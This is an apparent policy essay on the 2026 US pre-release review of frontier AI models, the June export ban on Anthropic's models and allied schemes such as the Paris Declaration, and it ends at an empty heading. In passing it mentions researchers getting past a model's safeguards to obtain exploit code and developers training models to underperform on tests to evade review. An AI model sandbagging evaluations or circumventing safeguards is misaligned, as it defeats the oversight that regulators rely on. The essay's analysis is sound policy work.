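# Whether a National Review of Frontier AI Models Can Be Matched Abroad

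## The US review and what matching it abroad could mean

Since June 2026, the United States government has asked AI companies to let it test their most capable models before release. The companies and the testers are mostly American, but the users live all over the world, so other governments have reason to ask whether they could run compatible reviews of their own. The answer depends first on what the American review involves, which is hard to establish because the White House published the order that created the review but withheld the rules for running it.

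### Frontier models and the reasons for testing them early

The review concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A model at the frontier now may be ordinary a year later. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in front. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

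Governments worry about people misusing frontier AI models, about the models malfunctioning or escaping control, and about wider damage such as mass job losses. Concern about misuse prompted the US government to act. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave it only to a few dozen vetted organisations. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Mythos reportedly found holes in widely used IT systems that human researchers had missed for decades. The same skill can help defenders repair a system or attackers break into it. Delaying release therefore gives officials time to measure what the model can do and lets the people who run banks and power grids start patching.

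Testing a model after release is a poor substitute for testing it before. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but by then customers depend on it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run them, and nobody can recall the copies.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it deals with the cyber defence of government networks, and only the short third section covers the review.

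Under that section, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The section doesn't list models or set a threshold in computing power. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the threshold is classified too, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". On its plain wording, the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) similarly concluded that the policy as a whole is about cybersecurity and national security, not AI safety more broadly.

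A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer may also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The text does not list any tests, set a pass mark, or specify what happens if a model does badly.

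The review window is "up to 30 days", cut from 90 in an earlier version, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported. It runs up to the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and the general public may have to wait longer. Most accounts, including HSF Kramer's, describe it instead as a period before public release. The difference matters to a foreign government because, if it counts as a trusted partner, its own testing would start when the American window closes. The order gives no place in this sequence to a government that isn't a trusted partner.

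The order is vague about who does the testing. It assigns the job of building the benchmark and the framework to the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of its standards institute, NIST.

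The order gives no role to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is odd because the government's specialist testers of frontier models work there. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers that are separate from the order. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site and not the strongest source, counts five laboratories that have signed one. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that NIST had announced its own plan to evaluate models before release, with a task force drawn from several agencies, and calls the plan a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy. When Axios asked why the order left CAISI out, a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer.

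In practice CAISI has remained closely involved, as the events of June showed. A foreign agency therefore has two American counterparts, an intelligence agency that holds the classified threshold and a civilian centre, CAISI, that has the testing agreements.

The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits only what officials may do under that section of the order and does not affect their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

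### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The authorities expected both releases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with developers, had both helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch.

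At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company could no longer give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and HSF Kramer reports that it had 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Export-control rules let the department send such a letter to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously ship freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about specific customers in China. This letter was unprecedented because it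 covered every foreigner in the world.

The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, under the "deemed export" doctrine. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a foreign person as, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

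The order banned only foreigners from using the two models, but Anthropic identified users by account and had no reliable way to check their nationality as they typed. The order took effect immediately, and each request the company answered for a foreigner could have been an offence. Anthropic therefore switched both models off worldwide, including for Americans.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a statutory power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied that rule to all countries. Both grounds apply only if access to a model counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009,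 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export, because the user never receives the technology itself.

The government can reply that access does leak the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. That seems a good argument, though a court might well defer to the executive on a matter of national security. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

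It is harder to judge whether the danger justified the order. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a stake in the results of these tests, but the government published no assessment of its own, so third parties, including allied governments, could not compare the two.

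The ban ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. For a little under three weeks, a decision in Washington had determined which models people in every other country could use, and it affected foreign trust even after the ban ended.

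### Licensing in effect

Many analysts now describe the American arrangement as licensing in effect, because companies cannot safely skip the nominally voluntary process when the government can block a release by other means. The shutdown alone doesn't prove this, since Anthropic had given the government a preview and cooperated for months, and the government still acted against it three days after release. Taken by itself, the episode supports nearly the opposite conclusion, that taking part gives a company no protection.

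On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, although no law required it to delay general release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and made clear that the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for general release on 8 July.

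Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic suggests the same thing. In the passages quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he recorded the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, was asked in Congress what would make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). His answer comes close to conceding that the voluntary pathway is backed by the threat of restrictions.

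The observers who use the word "licensing" differ in their politics. The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank and a consistent critic of this president. Stratfor, a geopolitical risk firm, worries in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the policy will slow American companies and help Chinese ones. HSF Kramer, writing for corporate clients, calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'".

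Still, an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and some route of appeal, and the American one has none of these that outsiders can see. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the fact. Mayer Brown allows for a milder reading, in which the department was improvising against one specific threat and may yet write narrower and more public rules. A foreign government that wanted to copy the American system would find very little procedure to copy beyond the power itself.

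### The unpublished framework and the White House Accord

The order called for a framework within 60 days, which was supposed to set out the procedure. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The document is not classified, but officials chose not to publish it. They showed it to selected companies at a meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so people in the industry have been working largely from memory. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies in the room agreed to the arrangement.

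Outsiders know about the framework from leaks, mainly those in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It covers closed models that combine state-of-the-art capabilities with national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open-weight models. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense for testing because later training can change what a model does, but leaves little time to fix serious problems. The framework has no process for companies to report incidents to the public.

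Axios's sources could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The framework's text was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether it forbids companies to share models with foreign governments at all. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.) If the framework does forbid this, most forms of matching are impossible until the US government changes its position. Otherwise, a developer could still bring in British testers on its own initiative, as Anthropic did before launching Fable 5. Within the US, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for the review because the secrecy left them knowing so little about it.

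On 29 September the administration added a second layer, this one public, when Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though the White House has since named SpaceX in place of xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord deals with internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up what it asked of the companies as "police yourselves".

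The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

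The Accord and the June review are easily confused because they involve the same companies and the same White House. Under the order, the government tests a model, whereas under the Accord, a company does its own checks and pays an auditor to review them. Other governments may find the Accord easier to use, because a company can show an auditor's report to anyone, while only people with American security clearances can see the results of a classified benchmark.

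### Five degrees of matching

"Matching" here means any arrangement that makes two governments' reviews fit together. People who call for it often mean quite different things, ranging from modest to close to utopian. Suppose an American developer plans to give a new model to its first outside partners on 31 March, and the British government wants a review as well. The two governments could do the following, from loosest to tightest.

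1. Share results. American officials test the model during March and tell London what they found. Britain may never touch the model. Each government keeps its own rules and makes its own decision.
2. Run the same window. Both governments get the model on 1 March and finish by 31 March. Each runs its own tests and need not tell the other anything. They have agreed on a calendar, and on which models it applies to.
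3. Test jointly. Evaluators from both countries examine the same model together under one plan and see the same raw results. They may still disagree about what the results mean.
4. Recognise results. Britain accepts the American test results in place of its own and does not repeat the tests, or the two divide the work, with one covering cyberattacks and the other biology. Britain still decides for itself what to do about the findings.
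5. Decide jointly on release. The developer goes ahead only when both governments agree. Neither can clear a model alone.

The ranking is based on how much a government gives up, and two governments need not go through the steps in order. Two agencies could recognise each other's results without having tested together, though they would probably want some shared experience first.

As far as outsiders can tell, the American rules affect each of these differently. Sharing results may be easy between friendly agencies, but the order promises developers nondisclosure and makes the benchmark secret, so American officials would need the company's consent and would have to decide what they can declassify. A common window has a partial precedent in Fable 5, which American and British testers both examined in the weeks before launch, though the developer arranged this and could have declined. Joint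 testing of cyber capabilities would require either letting foreign evaluators see the classified benchmark or agreeing on an unclassified one. Recognition would require Britain to rely on tests whose methods it may not be able to inspect, unless it relied only on CAISI's work and not on the NSA's.

A joint decision would require the Commerce Department to get a foreign government's agreement, whereas the June letter did not require agreement even from other US departments. Kessler told Congress that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, since the State, Defense and Energy departments need not sign off on an "is informed" letter as they do on licence applications.

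## The case for keeping the review national

Some people would see it as a strength that only Lutnick signed his letter. They think each government should review its own companies' models without tying itself to other governments, and that this applies above all to the United States, which has most of the companies.

The case for keeping the review national is scattered across the June order, statements by President Trump and his officials, and industry arguments against a long review. Its supporters disagree about how strict an American review should be, and some wanted no review at all. Their reasons concern security, competition and secrecy, and each is an argument against a different kind of matching abroad.

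### Securing American systems first

Defenders who get a model like Mythos first have a head start on attackers. Every extra organisation that holds the model early puts that head start at risk, because a thief could steal the model from it or an employee could leak what the model found. On this argument, a government should test the model and repair the systems it is responsible for before giving anyone else access, including allies.

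The order follows roughly that sequence. In the Federal Register text, Trump promises an "America First cybersecurity effort", and most of the instructions concern defences at home. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. Officials are also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The review window adds a head start over other partners.

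The administration has since taken more control over who receives models next. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of partners who get their cyber models early. The White House calls participation voluntary. An American request in September to withhold models from Britain went further.

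Countries share software, which weakens the case for keeping the review national. British and American hospitals run many of the same programs. If a British tester finds a flaw in one of these programs and the maker patches it, Americans are safer too. But the tester needs access to the model to find the flaw. Extra testers seem to help, since Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards after two governments had tested them.

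A defender of the national review can reply that Washington is free to send allies the patch without the model. That is a fair answer for common software, which American testers have every reason to check for flaws anyway. It is much weaker for equipment that only allies use, such as railway signalling equipment found only in Europe. No American team is likely to examine that equipment, and its owners can't use the model to examine it themselves. Americans would also gain little from a patch for it, so counting only American interests gives allied access the least weight in the cases where allies need it most. The security argument justifies a head start for the United States only until Americans have patched their systems, and the order sets no date by which allies would get access.

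### Delay, vetoes and the race with China

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto czar until late March, is the best-known advocate of the argument from competition. He reportedly raised the concern that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). He sees the race with China as potentially existential, according to Fortune (2026).

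Sacks was talking about an American review, but his reasoning applies with more force to several reviews at once. Suppose an American model needs clearance from three governments and each takes 30 days. The launch is delayed by 90 days if they review the model one after another, or by 30 days if they review it at the same time, and longer if any government is late.

Each additional government with a veto can also reduce a model's chance of approval. If five governments would each block a given model one time in ten, and they decided independently, the model would clear all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Governments looking at the same evidence would often agree, so the real figure would probably be higher. But another veto can never raise the chance of approval, and a Chinese developer outside the arrangement would face no veto.

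This is a good argument against joint decisions and sequential reviews, but it has little force against looser kinds of matching. Two governments can share results, or test during the same 30 days, without lengthening the schedule or giving each other a veto. Besides, no foreign government caused the shutdown of Fable 5 in June. Supporters of a national review could answer that Anthropic was at least able to bargain with its own government, and that an American company has much less influence over a foreign regulator.

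Exports are a harder problem for supporters of a national review, because the United States competes with China for foreign customers as well as for the best model. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that the June ban damaged the administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad, since it "brands allies as adversaries". Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance sent European customers looking for alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration declassified a good deal of material and tightened its rules, but the distrust lasted. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI. He wants Washington to conduct safety reviews with its G7 partners and through the international network of AI safety institutes.

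Kerry's evidence, though, is mostly about a ban rather than a review. A national review that ends on time and is followed immediately by worldwide release cuts nobody off. Many of those 135 projects also probably began before June. But as long as the same government can impose either an orderly review or a sudden ban without consulting anyone, foreign customers can't know in advance which they will get. A purely national system therefore has some commercial cost even when it works well.

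### How 90 days became 30

The argument from competition most visibly affected the length of the review window. The draft order that leaked in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. It already called the process voluntary and included the disclaimer about licensing. Some industry officials pushed to cut the 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm.

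Frazier and Rozenshtein support the 90-day review and think it is worth its drawbacks, but they concede that a company that takes part ships later than one that doesn't. They also doubt whether CAISI has the resources for it, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would have about six models under review at any one time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window.

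Trump was due to sign the 90-day version on Thursday 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) names three people who had spoken with Trump since the previous night: Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. PYMNTS noted that Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed the administration to shelve the order. The industry was divided, and a source told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order. Trump's explanation was that the country was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

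Some in the industry wanted a shorter window, while Sacks, according to one of Axios's sources, "hated" the order as a whole. The first group got more of what it wanted. University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how senior aides persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. He approved a revised text on the night of Monday 1 June and signed it the next day. The revised text cut the window from 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance, though BGR points out that the drafters had added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, called the 30 days a compromise, though it was much closer to the 14 days the companies had asked for than to the original 90.

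The shorter window also affects allies. In May an industry source told Axios that people were asking whether a company that shared a model with Washington for up to 90 days could still give it to allied countries for their own safety tests. Cutting the window to 30 days shortens the wait by two months for allies that must test after the Americans, but leaves those hoping to test alongside them only a month to do it.

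### Keeping methods and findings secret

The order gives no reason for its secrecy, but there are plausible ones. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid has to contain realistic attacks on power grids. Anyone who obtains the test learns which attacks American officials take seriously and, from the gaps, which ones they may have missed. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards shows others how to do the same until the developer fixes the problem. A developer that knew the test questions could also train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold for review.

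Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Secrecy is therefore a reason against sharing results and testing jointly, even where doing so would cause no delay and give nobody a veto.

When the government keeps a judgment secret, nobody outside it can correct a mistake, and its unpublished judgment about Fable 5 may have been wrong. Washington could still share classified findings abroad, since American and British intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for decades. Someone who favours a national review could accept all this and say that Washington should decide case by case whether to share findings, with no standing duty to do so. That position is coherent, but a foreign government couldn't plan around findings it might never receive.

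The secrecy covers the unclassified framework for running the review as well as the tests. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, have written to ask for the framework's release. They argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, because officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

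Publishing most of such a document would reveal little about weaknesses. An attacker gains little from learning how a company asks for a review or which officials take part. Passages on how the government guards the models may deserve protection, but officials could black those out and publish the rest. Other governments could then at least see what they would have to match.

### The refusal of a global structure

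The administration states its opposition to foreign control most firmly when discussing a world body. At a UN Security Council session on AI on 23 September 2026, the United States rejected a new global structure for governing the technology. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Trump, who was in New York for the General Assembly, as saying that the country "rejects" global efforts of this kind. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports the blunter phrase quoted in its title. Trump held to this position although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the Council for international cooperation.

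The position was at least a year old. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, had told the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's sympathetic *Kratsios On AI*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Space Daily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) also reports his reason, that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

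Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 25 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, proposed an alternative called "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies in which countries don't each try to build the whole supply chain. The timing was unfortunate, because he was asking other countries to rely on partners while the Commerce Department's order still kept all foreigners off Anthropic's best models. Even so, his proposal leaves room for agreements with friendly governments. The reviews Kerry recommends, with the G7 and the safety institutes, would need no world body, so an official could reject global governance and still accept them.

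The refusal has left Washington largely isolated. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the stance of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A supporter of the refusal could reply that other governments find it easy to favour shared control because the industry is mostly American.

It is less clear whether Trump objects to international rules in particular or to strong rules of any kind. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he then said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House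 press pool reports, also has "robust", but Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead. He could consistently favour a strict American review if he said "globalist", but if he said "robust", he was also opposing the powers that his own Commerce Department used in June.

Days before that speech, the department had issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get licences from Washington for advanced American chips. The aim was to stop China from using the computing power. Critics can fairly point out that the government is claiming a say over other countries' data centres while accepting no foreign say over its own AI. Its defenders would answer that the chips are American, and that they have always wanted America to control its own technology.

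## The case for linking reviews among allies

Kerry suggests that Washington review models together with the G7. This is one version of a broader view that a few governments that already trust one another should connect their reviews first and let others join later. People can hold this view whether or not they hope for an eventual world regulator.

### Why start with a few governments

Most of the leading developers are American, so an agreement between Washington and three or four partners would cover most frontier models. Adding another hundred countries would bring in almost no more developers, with the large exception of China. But this also makes a small group fragile, because if the United States stays out, the remaining members have few frontier models of their own to review.

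Allies bring skilled testers, such as those at Britain's AISI, and they bring customers. American developers want to sell in Europe and Japan, which gives governments there some bargaining power even if they have no leading developer at home.

A small group can also move faster than the UN, partly because secrets are easier to share among fewer governments. A government will share a delicate test result only with governments it trusts to protect it, so every pair of members needs that trust. Four governments make six pairs, while the UN's 193 members make 18,528. Nobody would negotiate pair by pair on that scale, but the difference may help explain why a sensitive finding might circulate among four governments and never reach the General Assembly.

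The Trump administration accepts much of this reasoning for supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who proposed "innovation sovereignty", is a main architect of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the chips, minerals and energy AI depends on. Brussels Report (2026) quotes his complaint to the Financial Times that no existing grouping is "purpose-built to manage the AI economy", and adds that he thinks the G7 and G20 may be too broad. Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF, a technology think tank.

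Pax Silica shows that a small group can start quickly and then grow, though perhaps only when members have few obligations. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind but notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. A group whose members had to hand over test results or hold back a popular model would probably grow more slowly.

### Chips for Peace

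A much more demanding plan comes from O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, an essay named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on nuclear energy. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies form the core of a group whose members would make three commitments:

1. Regulate at home. Any frontier system that a company develops or deploys in a member's territory would have to meet shared safety standards, limited to catastrophic risks. One emerging idea was to test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. A model without them would fall outside the scheme. For a model that had them, clear rules would determine whether and how the developer could deploy it.
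2. Share the benefits. The countries that gain most from AI would help the others, especially poorer ones, with subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
3. Limit outsiders. Members would coordinate export controls on chips, and possibly on cloud computing and the parameters of dangerous models, and would require developers to guard against theft.

The commitments support each other. Shared benefits compensate countries for the cost of regulating, and limits on outsiders stop a country from getting ahead by staying out and not regulating. Under the plan, a member that broke the rules could lose access to the chip supply chain. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and allied democracies accounted for more than 90% of that chain's value. TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands was the only company that could make the lithography machines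 needed to produce them.

O'Keefe proposed a central organisation that would publish standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safety, and each member would write them into its own law. He proposed this rather than a world regulator because he thought governments would refuse to let one control their AI industries. Inspectors from the organisation and from other members would check compliance. Governments could then recognise one another's test results fairly easily, since everyone would be testing against the same standard.

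In July 2024, O'Keefe treated catastrophic misuse as a problem for future models. His main example was biological weapons, for which he judged the models of the time not very useful. Less than two years later, Mythos made cyberattacks an immediate concern.

The threat of exclusion has weakened too. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips, came fairly close to O'Keefe's third commitment, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the administration to keep some form of tiers in any replacement and to use chips as leverage with undecided countries. In December 2025 Washington instead authorised sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets American policy as a decision to focus more on staying ahead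 and expanding markets, and less on slowing competitors.

That interpretation may go too far, since the Commerce Department's November rule on data centres in Singapore and elsewhere was meant to keep computing power from China. Still, a threat to cut off chips has less force against a country that can buy some of them anyway. Chinese companies also already build frontier models. If Anthropic's tests are right, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that got Fable 5 banned, so outsiders already have part of what O'Keefe wanted to keep from them.

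The plan also assumed that the United States would lead in writing shared safety rules, but the current administration shows little interest in doing so. O'Keefe expected that allies might one day ask for procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". The June export-control order made such procedures look more necessary but also harder to get.

The idea of combining common standards with national enforcement has held up better, because it could work without chip controls or American leadership. Several governments agreed to a similar but much weaker arrangement in Paris in November.

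### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. They produced a text known as both the Paris Declaration and the Paris Call. The full text is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The most important promise for matching reviews is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework is to focus on misuse, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that become too autonomous or escape control. Its scope is much wider than that of the American order, which depends on cyber capabilities alone. The signatories intend to build on existing work, including that of the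 international network of government testing institutes.

They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks, test protocols and results. Comparison depends on a common format. If a British team reports that a model completed six of ten simulated break-ins, while a Japanese team reports that the same model gives "substantial help" to a novice attacker, nobody can tell whether the two teams agree. If both had recorded the task, the tools allowed, the number of attempts and the success rate, a third government could compare the results.

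Sharing only "non-sensitive" findings excludes much of what other governments would most like to know, such as how a tester got around a model's safeguards. The text also doesn't define "non-sensitive", so a cautious government could withhold nearly everything and still keep its promise.

The signatories want to align how they classify incidents and to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signatories have agreed only to explore whether this needs a new mechanism.

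Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. They also promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves a company plenty of room to refuse.

The declaration provides for a limited form of sharing results, the loosest of the five degrees of matching. It also prepares for recognition, because a government can more easily accept another's tests if both use the same methods. But it contains no review window and doesn't require anyone to test a model before release. National authorities keep their power to set or recognise standards, and no government needs another's consent to a release.

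Nine governments signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early reports give different numbers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI.

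The group includes Bahrain and Sierra Leone but not Germany, Australia or South Korea, so it isn't really a group of close allies. A group that publishes only harmless findings has little reason to vet its members. Governments that wanted to test models jointly or share secrets would need a smaller, more carefully chosen group, perhaps a few of the Paris signatories.

The United States did not sign the declaration, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc reports. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers, support it. Their support will matter less if the unpublished American framework forbids them to share models with foreign governments. They could then keep their promise to outside evaluators only after release or with evaluators the US government approves.

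### The complaint that it lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. For example, members could agree not to allow the release of a model that can break into a power grid unaided until safeguards reliably block it. Without shared limits, two governments can make opposite decisions from identical test results. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the United States and China.

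The complaint is fair as a description of the text. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and many of its promises are to work on something. Its supporters can reply that the signatories set out only to lay foundations, and that measurement must come before limits. A limit on cyber capability means little until testers in different countries measure that capability the same way. This is a good reply if the common standards do follow. The repository should provide an early check, because outsiders will be able to see whether governments have posted comparable results there.

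Supporters can also point out that the declaration remains open to new signatories and that Britain, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. This would follow the small-group strategy, in which a few governments draft standards and a larger forum adopts them. The strategy requires a fairly stable core, however, and so far governments have signed some declarations and not others. France, the host in Paris, had not signed September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted, even though the Paris text cites that call as groundwork.

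### Pax Silica and the American exception

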